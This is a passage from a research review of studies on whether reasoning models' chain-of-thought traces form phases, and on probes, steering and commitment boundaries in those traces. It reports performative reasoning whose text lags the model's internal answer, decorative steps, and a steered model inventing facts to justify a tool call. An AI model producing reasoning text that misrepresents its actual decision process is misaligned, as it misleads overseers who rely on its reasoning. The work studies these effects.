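| Comparison with phases | Names only | Share of each phase in each regime | Normalised mutual information |

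The difference in layers matters because, as Harrasse and colleagues warn, the last layer mostly reflects the choice of the next token. They recommend middle layers, but the figures in their main comparison come from the last layer of the three smaller pairs. Their regimes may therefore partly describe the next word, as may the features that Zhang and colleagues steered.

The two groups disagree less about compression than their papers' titles suggest. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced the encoder with PCA, traces broke up into many short-lived regimes, so both groups have evidence that PCA hides whatever phases exist. They could settle more of the dispute by applying both kinds of compression to the same layer of the same traces and comparing the resulting regimes with a single set of labels.

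### What the case for phases requires

The idea that a trace consists of phases combines several claims:

1. Activations behave alike for several sentences in a row.
2. The change from one phase to the next is abrupt.
3. The phases are more than position in the trace or type of token.
4. They match what the model is doing.
5. Changing the phase inside the model changes its reasoning.

A switching system can fit well even if only some of these are true.

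### How long regimes last

Harrasse and colleagues compared traces for GSM8K problems that both a reasoning model and its base model had solved, using five regimes for each model. An unbroken stretch in one regime averaged 8.65 sentences for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 2.86 for its base model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the averages were 4.73 and 2.18. The difference therefore doesn't arise just because reasoning models get more answers right.

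It could still arise because reasoning models write longer traces. If activations drift slowly from the beginning of a trace to the end, each of five regimes will cover more sentences in a longer trace. None of the study's four main controls compares traces of equal length.

In another control, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each trace before fitting the system. The average stretch for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04, and the system predicted the next activation worse than a single linear rule did. This shows that sentence order matters, but shuffling also destroys a gradual drift, so this control can't distinguish drift from phases.

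Even 3.04 is surprisingly long, since five equally common regimes in random order would produce stretches averaging 1.25 sentences. Something else must account for some of the persistence. One regime may be much more common than the rest, or different problems may fall into different regimes.

The encoder may also make regimes look more persistent than they are, because it is trained to represent neighbouring sentences similarly. Harrasse and colleagues retrained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. On GSM8K, the chance of staying in the same regime fell from 0.82 to 0.76 in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 0.74 to 0.50 in its base model. The reasoning model still had the higher chance in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the new pairs still train the encoder to represent sentences from the same trace similarly, which also favours staying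 in one regime. The test with PCA avoids this problem. It found short-lived regimes, although Harrasse and colleagues report that it preserved the overall difference between base and reasoning models.

They also varied a prior that they describe as encouraging persistence, and found almost no effect. In their formula the prior adds the same amount to every transition, so it would not have favoured persistence.

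The effect of training on persistence is also mixed. Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and examined it at several points during training. On MATH-500, the effective number of regimes rose from two to nine in the first quarter of the run, but the chance of staying in the same regime fell throughout. They conclude that reasoning training shapes this structure and that the base model did not already have it. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, however, reports that base models already show differences between step numbers, and that reasoning training mainly brings the activations sooner to a state associated with stopping.

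One of Harrasse and colleagues' own tests supports a middle position. They applied rules fitted to the base version of a model to traces from the reasoning version, and vice versa. Predictive fit dropped by about 25% in the first case and by 17% in the second, so the two versions share much of how their activations move.

### Abrupt or gradual change

A switching system assigns each step to one regime or another, so it always produces sharp boundaries. Evidence that activations change abruptly must therefore come from another source.

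Harrasse and colleagues derive one possible test. If activations have K regimes and a researcher fits K + 1, the extra regime can be a copy of an existing one. The system can then switch between the two copies without worsening the fit, which lowers its chance of staying in the same regime. A sudden drop in that chance just above some number of regimes would therefore be a sign that the number is real, and Harrasse and colleagues report such a drop.

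The number of regimes found varies by dataset, however. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, it was 3.0 on MATH-500 and 7.4 on SVAMP, a set of much easier, short arithmetic problems. It is hard to see why a model would need more than twice as many phases for the easier problems.

Switching also improves prediction only slightly. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it raised R² for the reasoning models by 0.035 to 0.064 over a single linear rule. The base model gained more in all six comparisons. On GSM8K, for example, R² rose by 0.088 for the Llama base model and 0.039 for the reasoning model. If reasoning training made phases more distinct, we would expect the reasoning models to gain more.

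Some changes in activations look sudden. Carson and Reisizadeh gave two models misleading prompts at set points in a series of about 50 sentences, on subjects such as vaccination. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score from its answer. The scores clustered near 0 and 1. A system with three regimes predicted whether a trace would end on the low or high side with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B-IT.

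Here the researchers' own prompts caused the switch, so the experiment provides little evidence about boundaries in undisturbed reasoning. A score between 0 and 1 can also make a steady change look sudden. If the logarithm of the odds rises by 2 with each sentence, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The abrupt move towards a confident answer that Xu and colleagues found with entropy may also reflect a steady change, because entropy is not proportional to the evidence behind an answer.

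There is clearer evidence of a distinct transition at the end of the reasoning. *reasoning residual stream shift*, a case study of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, found a direction in the activations that separates reasoning from the final answer at many layers. The activation's position along this direction changes sign sharply where the answer begins. So the model in which Gupta and Kumar found no discrete phases has at least one sharp transition, though it may depend on the special marker that separates the reasoning from the answer in the text.

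Activations might also follow something between a handful of regimes and one smooth rule. Goffinet and Carlson's *Variational Bayesian Inference and Learning for Continuous Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* describes a system that moves gradually through a continuous range of linear regimes. In such a system, "calculating" could shade into "checking" over several sentences. Fitting both this system and an ordinary switching system to reasoning traces would test whether changes are abrupt much better than comparing the switching system with a single linear rule.

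A switching system can be useful even if its regimes don't correspond to real phases. Abbas's *Reasoning as a Dynamical System* set three modes in advance (normal, insight and backtrack) and fitted them to a process reward model's scores, not to activations. The system predicted success on GSM8K with an AUC of 0.85. This result isn't evidence that reasoning has three modes, because Abbas chose that number.

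### Position and wording

A regime that depends only on position in the trace would still look like a phase, because it would last several sentences and always come at the same point. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this can happen. Yu and colleagues cut traces at markers such as "Step 1:" and built a matrix from the token activations of each step. They described each step by its matrix's 64 largest eigenvalues, which measure how much of the activity lies along each of the matrix's main directions. They then used k-means clustering to sort the steps into five states.

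The matrix is a running total of each step's contribution, so its eigenvalues can never shrink as the trace goes on. If all steps were identical, the eigenvalues at step 4 would be four times those at step 1. Clustering the eigenvalues will therefore tend to sort steps by position, regardless of their content.

The results look much like that. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about social situations, the average positions of the five states were about 1.2, 1.6, 2.1, 3.1 and 6.5. The positions were nearly identical for commonsense questions and grade-school mathematics. Yu and colleagues named the states after reading the steps in them, but for the social questions "scenario description" comes fourth, after "answer synthesis", which is an odd order for phases of reasoning.

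Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, use the same kind of clustering with seven states. They measure how much the relations between a step's tokens change from one layer to the next, and describe the differences between states as phase-like. The pattern varies between examples, each from a different set of questions. The change was largest in the last state for a Gemma and a Llama model, but smallest in that state for a Phi model. If the states mostly reflect a step's position, these are differences between early and late steps.

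He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, define phases by position from the outset. They object to comparing traces by step number, because step 2 may be setup in one solution and the main calculation in another. They stretch every trace over the same number of phases. With five phases, for example, a three-step solution fills the first, third and fifth.

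Grouping activations by step number produced groups that matched clusters in the activations with a normalised mutual information of 0.36. Grouping by relative phase raised this to 0.53. But the first figure comes from traces for many questions and the second from traces for one question at a time, so part of the improvement may come from holding the question fixed. The question makes a large difference to activations. In the same study, a probe for whether the final answer would be correct had an average AUC of 0.68 across GSM8K questions, but only 0.55 when ranking traces for the same question.

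Harrasse and colleagues did not include position or token type in their main controls. This is a serious gap because Gupta and Kumar found that regimes were related to both in a model that the two studies share. The regimes could simply reflect whether a sentence ends with a full stop, a question mark or a full stop merged with a line break. The layout changes proposed earlier for boundary probes would also test this.

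Gupta and Kumar report chi-squared values of 2,343 for position and 293 for token type, but these leave the size of the position effect uncertain, because chi-squared grows with the number of observations as well as with the strength of a relationship. Some link with position is also unavoidable, since conclusions come late. A comparison within the same part of each trace, like the one in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, would be more informative.

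### Do regimes match what the model is doing?

Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label the sentences of GSM8K traces by function, using categories such as planning, computation and self-checking. Some regimes specialised in particular functions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. The 8-billion-parameter model also had one regime for both functions, while the 14-billion-parameter model had a separate regime for each. Final answers mostly had their own regime, but plans and problem setup were spread over several.

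These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing each regime's share of all sentences. If the first of these regimes held 70% of all sentences, a share of 78% would mean little. One would also expect a regime for final answers if regimes followed position, because final answers come last.

Still, the two groups' results may really conflict here. Suppose a fifth of all sentences express uncertainty or check something, and the regime contains 78% of these sentences and 30% of the rest. The normalised mutual information between the regime and these functions would then be about 0.13, over 20 times the highest value Gupta and Kumar found. Differences in layer, compression or labels could explain a gap of that size, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

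If the specialisation holds up, it supports a limited claim about phases. The model would have a recognisable state for doubt and checking, but planning and setup would not form separate units. Segmenting a trace this way would mark where checking starts and ends and leave much of the rest undivided.

### Changing the regime

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal. In the first, a "state swap", they exchanged the linear rules among the regimes, and the system predicted activations much worse. But they changed only the statistical system, not the language model. The worse predictions show that the regimes have different rules. Exchanging the two lines fitted to the smooth curve in the earlier example would also worsen predictions.

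The second experiment did change a language model. Harrasse and colleagues took problems that a base model had failed in all eight attempts and steered it towards the reasoning model's dynamics:

1. At every 20th token, they found the reasoning model's regime that was closest to the base model's current activation.
2. They looked up the regime most likely to come next.
3. They pushed the activation in the direction in which that regime's rule would move it, compared with the average over all possible next regimes.

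With eight new attempts per problem, the steered models solved between 22% and 60% of the problems, depending on the model and dataset. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 60% on GSM8K.

The comparison figure of zero is misleading because Harrasse and colleagues chose problems the model had already failed to solve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight more unsteered attempts. A fair comparison needs new unsteered attempts and attempts with random pushes of the same size, but Harrasse and colleagues report neither.

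The experiment also does little to test switching between regimes. When a regime has a 0.8 chance of continuing, the most likely next regime is the same one, so most pushes probably strengthened the current regime instead of starting a new one. And the researchers applied the pushes every 20 tokens, even mid-sentence, although they had fitted the regimes to sentence ends.

Other steering experiments suggest that an intervention can work without discrete phases. He and colleagues divided each trace into equal phases and, for each phase, found the direction that separates successful from unsuccessful traces for the same question. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along the first phase's direction raised its GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3%. The gain shrank to 0.7 points in the third phase and to zero in the fourth and fifth. They explain that an early push can affect more of the reasoning that follows.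 A gradual process would give the same pattern under this equal division.

*Reasoning-finetuning repurposes latent representations in base models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that makes R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack when added to the latter's activations. Finding this direction did not require a system of regimes. A model's activations could move any distance along such a direction, and the model could start to backtrack once they had moved far enough. The text would then show a clear break even though the activations had changed gradually.

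### Looking below the sentence

Most of these studies start by dividing the text at fixed points. Two groups, Carson and Reisizadeh, and Harrasse and colleagues, use one activation per sentence. The other three groups that define states or phases divide traces at written step markers. These methods can join sentences or steps but not split them, so they would not detect the mid-calculation change in the club's fees example.

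Carson and Reisizadeh justify tracking activations from one sentence end to the next by comparing the sizes of changes. Changes between tokens were small and noisy and mostly reflected syntax, while changes between sentence ends were far larger. But sentence ends are many tokens apart, so the changes between them could be larger even if the activations moved steadily. Carson and Reisizadeh also removed the smallest changes between sentences before fitting their system, which would make the rest of the trace look more abrupt.

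Gupta and Kumar's regimes tracked types of token, which suggests that they fitted their system to single tokens. That avoids fixing the boundaries in advance, but activations differ so much between, say, a digit and a conjunction that a system with a few regimes may use them all to separate types of token. It would then fail to capture slower changes in the reasoning.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured the distance between the activations of neighbouring tokens at every layer. It gave more weight to the layers that changed a token's activation most, and averaged the result over the trace. In reasoning models, the average was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, especially in mathematics and science. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the average helped predict correctness even among traces of similar length.

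The individual distances could locate a boundary if a large jump marked the start of a new step, but an average for the whole trace can't. Researchers would first have to remove the part of each jump that depends only on which two tokens are involved. Furuya and Tanimura leave out the embedding layer for a similar reason, since changes there reflect only the tokens' identity.

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses sudden changes at single tokens to detect likely errors. The method monitors the residual stream at one layer while a model writes. When the stream's direction reverses abruptly and an entropy test is also met, the method goes back to an earlier point in the text and steers the model from there. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% on MATH-500 with this method, against a baseline of 28.8%.

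The two papers by Gupta and Kumar are compatible, since activations could drift smoothly through most of a trace and still reverse at a few tokens. But the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the reversals are boundaries, because a second attempt with steering might help wherever in the trace it starts.

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, come closest to letting activations set their own boundaries. Their method, discrete sequence chunking, works as follows:

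1. Sort the values of each neuron into a few groups, and replace each value with the number of its group.
2. Write the network's state at each token as a string of these numbers.
3. Find pairs of neighbouring strings that often occur together, and merge each pair into a chunk.
4. Repeat with the new chunks, so that common sequences of states grow into longer units.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small recurrent network, which carries its memory in a single changing state. They trained the network on sequences in which the letters ABCD kept recurring among other letters. The network's states while reading ABCD also recurred, so the method could merge them into a chunk without information about where the pattern began.

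The method suits networks with few neurons. An activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, and two tokens would count as the same state only if each number fell in the same group for both tokens. For large models, Wu and colleagues developed two other methods, which find recurring activity patterns at single tokens but do not divide a sequence over time.

Compressing the activations first could make the original method practical for reasoning traces, but the method would still look for recurring sequences. It would find stock phrases more easily than a step the model takes only once, such as the idea that solves a particular problem.

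## Whether activations reveal which steps matter and when the answer is settled

A probe might find a step that the answer depends on, even one that occurs only once, if activations differ between such steps and other steps. A similar probe could show when the answer is settled, which would mark at least one boundary in the trace based on what the model has computed.

### Steps the model can do without

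Most resampling experiments test one sentence at a time, so they miss sentences that can replace each other. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) instead removed many steps at once. They split traces at sentence ends and blank lines, then looked for a core, which is a set of steps that still leads to the correct answer but no longer does if any one step is removed. They tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and HARP.

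A set of steps has to pass two tests. The first is sufficiency: the model sees only the question and these steps, must answer at once, and has to be right in at least four of five attempts. The second is attainability, which requires the shortened text to be something the model might plausibly have written. With P for perplexity, it is

attainability = 1 − [P(set) − P(full trace)] / [P(answer alone) − P(full trace)]

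Suppose the answer has a perplexity of 2 after the full trace and 22 straight after the question. A set that gives a perplexity of 5 then scores 1 − (5 − 2)/(22 − 2) = 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.8. Without this test, the sentence "The answer is 48" would count as a perfect core.

Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model usually failed without reasoning. They deleted steps that revealed the answer on their own, and cut each trace at the first point where the text so far passed both tests. The text before the cut contained 34% to 64% of the steps on average, depending on the model and dataset.

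An opening of 60 steps has about 10¹⁸ possible subsets, so they used a greedy search. It removes one step at a time and keeps the removal if the remaining steps still pass. The result depends on the order of removal, and they compared three:

- The activation-based order uses gradients, which measure how strongly the probabilities of later tokens depend on each earlier step. It first drops steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the opening part, then tries the others from least to most influential.
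- The judge's order comes from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which reads the trace, picks steps to drop and ranks the rest.
- The random order uses no information about the steps.

The table gives the size of the core as a share of the opening part. The averages and ranges are over the five models.

| Order of removal | HARP, average | HARP, range | MATH-500, average | MATH-500, range |
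|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based | 26.2% | 23.0–28.1% | 24.4% | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 28.3% | 24.1–32.1% | 27.2% | 21.8–33.4% |
| Judge | 38.0% | 31.7–41.4% | 36.9% | 31.4–42.5% |

The gradients improved on random removal by only two or three percentage points, and random removal did better for one model on HARP, so most of the shortening comes from testing each removal. Random removal also beat the judge in all ten combinations of model and dataset, possibly because the judge drops connecting remarks first, which leaves text that the model assigns low probability and that soon fails the attainability test.

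A trace can have more than one core. If it states twice that children pay half, the search will remove whichever statement it tries first and then have to keep the other. A step's importance in this sense therefore depends on which other steps are kept. In a separate experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed or replaced single steps, and the answer rarely changed. But when steps are removed together, about a quarter of the opening part has to stay.

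A core also does not divide a trace into segments, since it contains only some of the steps (roughly 14 of 97 for GPT-OSS-20B on HARP), and these need not be adjacent.

### Probes for importance

To train probes, Nikankin and colleagues labelled the steps in the activation-based core as important and those dropped in the first stage of the search as removable. They left out the steps in between, which made up 40% to 53% of the opening part, so the probes only had to classify the clearer cases.

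The probe received a step's activations from all layers, averaged over its tokens. It was right at least 80% of the time on sets with equal numbers of important and removable steps. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which classified steps from their text, was right at most 60% of the time. The probe used no text after the step, so the model's activations predict whether a step is removable before the model has written what follows. The probe's accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points when the model was given a step without the earlier text.

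The comparison with the judge favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples while the judge had none. The judge was also instructed to call a step essential if any later sentence lost its logical basis without it, which is stricter than the rule used for the labels. ModernBERT, a smaller language model that Nikankin and colleagues trained on the same labels with the full context, is a fairer comparison. It still did worse than the probe, but better than a version trained without context.

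This result could be circular because the labels come from the model's gradients and the probes read the same model's activations. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on labels from the random order of removal, which uses no gradients. Accuracy was between 75% and 83%, close to the original figures, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The probes therefore detect something about removability itself. The control also suggests that many steps are either kept in most orders or removed in most orders, since otherwise the labels from a random order would be unpredictable.

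Information may also leak between the training and test sets. Nikankin and colleagues describe splitting the data by labelled step rather than by problem, so steps from one trace could be in both sets. Because traces differ greatly in how many of their steps are removable, a probe could learn to recognise a trace and guess whether a step is removable from the trace's other steps. Without the context, it would lose much of this advantage. Testing the probes only on new problems would show how much this matters.

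Nikankin and colleagues had a second model read the first model's traces and trained probes on the second model's activations. These probes predicted the first model's labels about as well as probes on the first model's own activations did. Since the second model received only the text, the information must be available there to a reader with the right training, even if Gemini could not find it when asked.

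The models don't seem to store this information in the same form. Nikankin and colleagues mapped one model's activations onto another's and reused the second model's probe. Each probe scored between 77% and 83% on its own model, but accuracy on the mapped activations was 65% to 70% within the DeepSeek family and 50% to 67% between families.

### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer. After each sentence of a trace, they ended the reasoning, made the model answer and recorded its confidence, measured by the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most.

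With invented numbers, confidence after seven successive sentences might look like this:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Change | | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The boundary is sentence 5, where the rise is nearly five times the next largest.

Scalena and colleagues studied three models on mathematics, logic and science problems. On average, the boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace in Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Its position depended more on the model than on the problems. Nikankin and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's text became sufficient for the answer after about 64% of the steps, so two different tests gave similar turning points for this model.

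The same measurements can divide the text before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues classify sentences by whether, after each one, the model has no confident answer, is confident of an answer it later abandons, or is confident of its final answer. A trace with several abandoned answers would have several boundaries. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens if they contained at least one abandoned answer and 306 if they contained none. Different traces for the same problem mostly shared their abandoned answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these stages seem to depend partly on the problem.

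### Is the largest rise special?

Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, and Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which confidence was at least 0.5 higher at the end than without any reasoning. They would therefore have found a boundary even if confidence grew slowly.

In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. If 100 rises came at random from an exponential distribution, the largest would typically be only about 1.2 times the second. The difference is evidence that the largest rise is more than the biggest of many random ones. A steady change in the log odds could also look sudden, but the odds would have to grow about thirtyfold with each sentence to produce a ratio of 4.6. Confidence would then go from low to high within about three sentences, which is still abrupt.

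Other results support this. Confidence in gpt-oss-20b's traces was mostly near its starting or final level. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between those levels in all traces from all models. However, Scalena and colleagues give the ratio only for gpt-oss-20b, which moves to its answer more directly than the other two models on hard mathematics problems.

Confidence may rise sharply because a model that has just written its answer can copy it. Its confidence should then jump at that sentence even if it worked the answer out gradually. The forced answers in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment also favoured computation sentences. Nikankin and colleagues deleted sentences that gave away the answer, but Scalena and colleagues kept them. Some commitment boundaries may therefore just be the places where the answer first appears in the text.

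Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by 1 to 5 and checked whether the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, changes before the boundary | Answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is uneven. Scalena and colleagues deleted everything after the boundary when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model could not use later checks to recover. They left the whole correct derivation in place when they changed the later numbers. Changing the earlier numbers while keeping the text after the boundary would be a fairer comparison.

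They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But changing half of the numbers in that text altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model evidently still uses it. The later sentences in an unaltered trace may have little effect because they agree with the answer.

The wording gives little sign of when the answer stops changing. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after that point as before it, so a rule that splits the reasoning at these words would keep producing steps long after the answer had settled.

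Probes do better but are not precise. Scalena and colleagues trained a small probe on activations at sentence ends to tell the three kinds of sentence apart. They report that it detected the boundary to within two sentences in 62% to 99% of traces, depending on the model and dataset, but identified the exact sentence in only 0% to 27%.

Even the two-sentence tolerance is doubtful. The median delay ranged from 3% to 47% of the trace, and two sentences would make up 47% of a trace only if it were very short. In the more detailed results, detections, early alarms and misses add up to about 100%, so late alarms cannot be a separate category. The detection rate therefore probably includes traces in which the probe responded much later. The probe can usually detect that the model has settled on an answer, but it locates that point poorly.

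### Decisions before the reasoning starts

Some decisions can be predicted from activations before the model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool (an external program such as a weather service), using the activation just before the first reasoning token. They tested each model on two sets of requests, and the probe's AUC was above 0.90 in all four cases and above 0.95 in three.

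The probe's prediction at this point matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the decision in up to a fifth of cases.

Predicting a model's choice from its activations on the prompt does not necessarily show that the choice is already settled. Some requests came with no suitable tool, and the activations could represent that fact before the choice is made. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report a classifier given only the text of the request, which would show how much of the choice can be predicted from the request alone.

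The probes did worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and then recovered. The model may have become less certain when it started to deliberate. The drop could also come from the tokens, because the probe before the reasoning always reads the same position in the prompt format, while the token 5% of the way in varies.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models along the direction that separates calling a tool from not calling one. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. They computed the direction from activations before the reasoning but also applied it throughout the reasoning, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the decision but does not show that the model decided early.

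The text often changed to fit the steered choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that setting the volume was the correct action and set it to 100. Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed. On one of the sets, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and in 53 of these they found that it had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

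### Reasoning that continues after the model could answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole trace in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. At each point they compared a probe, a forced answer and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. They call reasoning performative when the model's activations already reveal a confident answer that the text does not.

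Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at this, so Boppana and colleagues used a probe that combines activations from many tokens. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. To measure this mismatch, they compared how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy over the trace, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate.

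| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's final answer became clear from its text about as early as from its activations. For GPT-OSS, the gap between text and activations on those questions was still about half as large as on MMLU. Within the DeepSeek family, probes applied at the start of the reasoning predicted the final answer more accurately in larger models.

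"Performative" may be too strong for some of this reasoning. On an easy question, a model's first guess is usually also its final answer, so a probe that detects the first guess will predict the final answer well from the start. The reasoning may still be a real check that usually confirms the guess. To establish that it is only for display, researchers would have to show that the model would keep its answer even if the check found an error.

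Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark turning points (backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations) in 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces for MMLU. The 215 traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout had about one turning point in 50 steps, compared with one in 22 in the others. The researchers write in their abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but the rate in the confident traces was a little under half the rate in the others, which is too high to support that claim.

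For segmentation, it matters more whether a written turning point falls where the answer changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probe's leading answer and checked the next ten steps for written reconsiderations. In DeepSeek-R1, these were about twice as common after such a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the written turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also varied a lot with the window size and threshold. On one question about Python, the text and the probe changed together when the reasoning reached a difference between two versions of the language. But there was no consistent way to locate a change in the activations from a "Wait" in the text, or the reverse.

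### Decorative steps

A single step can also look useful but have little effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call such steps decorative and measure them with a True-Thinking Score. They slightly change the numbers in a step, make the model answer immediately after it, and record how much the probability of the model's original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text changed too. The score is the average size of the two changes in probability.

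The second test is there for redundant steps. Suppose a model has worked out that the tickets cost 48 euros and then checks the sum. The probabilities of the answer 48, invented here, might be:

| Earlier text | Check intact | Check altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score of 0.305 shows that the model can use the check when the earlier calculation is wrong, although the first test alone would suggest that the check is useless.

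Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005. By this definition, nearly 60% of steps on MATH were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Traces mixed high-scoring and low-scoring steps. In a post about an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that 12% of self-checking steps in one model and 21% in another fell below the threshold, so most self-checks had at least some effect.

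A low score can have another cause, however. Early in a trace, the model may be unable to give its final answer even with the step intact. The probability of that answer is then close to zero with or without the step, and so is the difference, even if the rest of the solution depends on the step. If confidence mostly jumps at one sentence, as Scalena and colleagues found, many earlier steps will get low scores for this reason. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps score higher on average. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which might matter only later.

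They also removed steps from traces and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The score therefore separates more useful steps from less useful ones. The result is weaker evidence that the low-scoring steps do nothing, because Nikankin and colleagues could remove about 70% of steps in a random order, as long as they tested each removal.

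Activations seem to influence whether a model uses a step. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference between activations in high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to steps with altered numbers that the model had been ignoring. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, 55% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 4% when they added a random direction instead. This suggests the model had started using the altered numbers. The reverse direction made the model ignore harmful steps, but random directions often did so too. On AIME problems, the reverse direction corrected 91% of one Nemotron model's wrong answers, and a random direction corrected 77%.

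### Is a written step still a unit of thought?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) separates three views of what drives reasoning: the content of the text, the path of the activations, and the amount of computation that writing makes possible. These views have different implications for whether a written step is a unit of thought. If the text drives reasoning, written steps are the obvious place to look for units. If the activations do, a written step is at best a partial report of a unit. If only the amount of computation matters, a step helps by giving the model more forward passes, and where it begins and ends has no special meaning.

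The experiments with altered numbers are evidence against the last view, at least for mathematics. Changing a 7 to a 9 leaves the amount of computation almost the same, but changing 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary altered the answer in 39% of runs. These experiments can't distinguish between the other two views, because altering the text also changes the activations.

Wang favours studying activations by default, but treats probe results as evidence only about timing unless an intervention supports them. Wang also accepts that a model can reason through its written steps when a task forces it to produce intermediate results. The DeepSeek-R1 results are consistent with this. The answer appeared in the activations before the text on MMLU, where questions mostly need recall, but at about the same time in both on GPQA, where questions need several steps.

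Early answers are therefore a serious problem for the idea that each written step brings the model closer to a decision. They are less of a problem for the idea that a step produces an intermediate result, because nearly all the experiments here track only the final answer or action. A model's most likely answer might be 48 euros from the start, even if the model computes the price of one ticket only when it writes the sentence about it.

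Researchers could test this by training probes to read intermediate results, such as the 12 euros, and recording when each becomes readable. If each result became readable during the sentence that calculates it, that would support treating the written step as a unit of computation, even when the final answer was predictable from the start. If several results became readable together, many sentences before the model wrote them, the model would be writing down work it had already done.

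## Uses in monitoring and in training

Developers divide traces into steps whether or not the steps match anything inside the model. They reward steps in training, check them for errors or harmful content, and stop the reasoning when more steps seem useless. For these purposes, a unit only has to work better than the alternatives. A few studies have tested whether the choice of unit makes a difference.

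### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a trace. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines it as a function that takes a trace and returns a list of pairs, each containing a step and its reward, so the division into steps is part of the reward model. An outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole trace, is the case where the whole trace is the only step.

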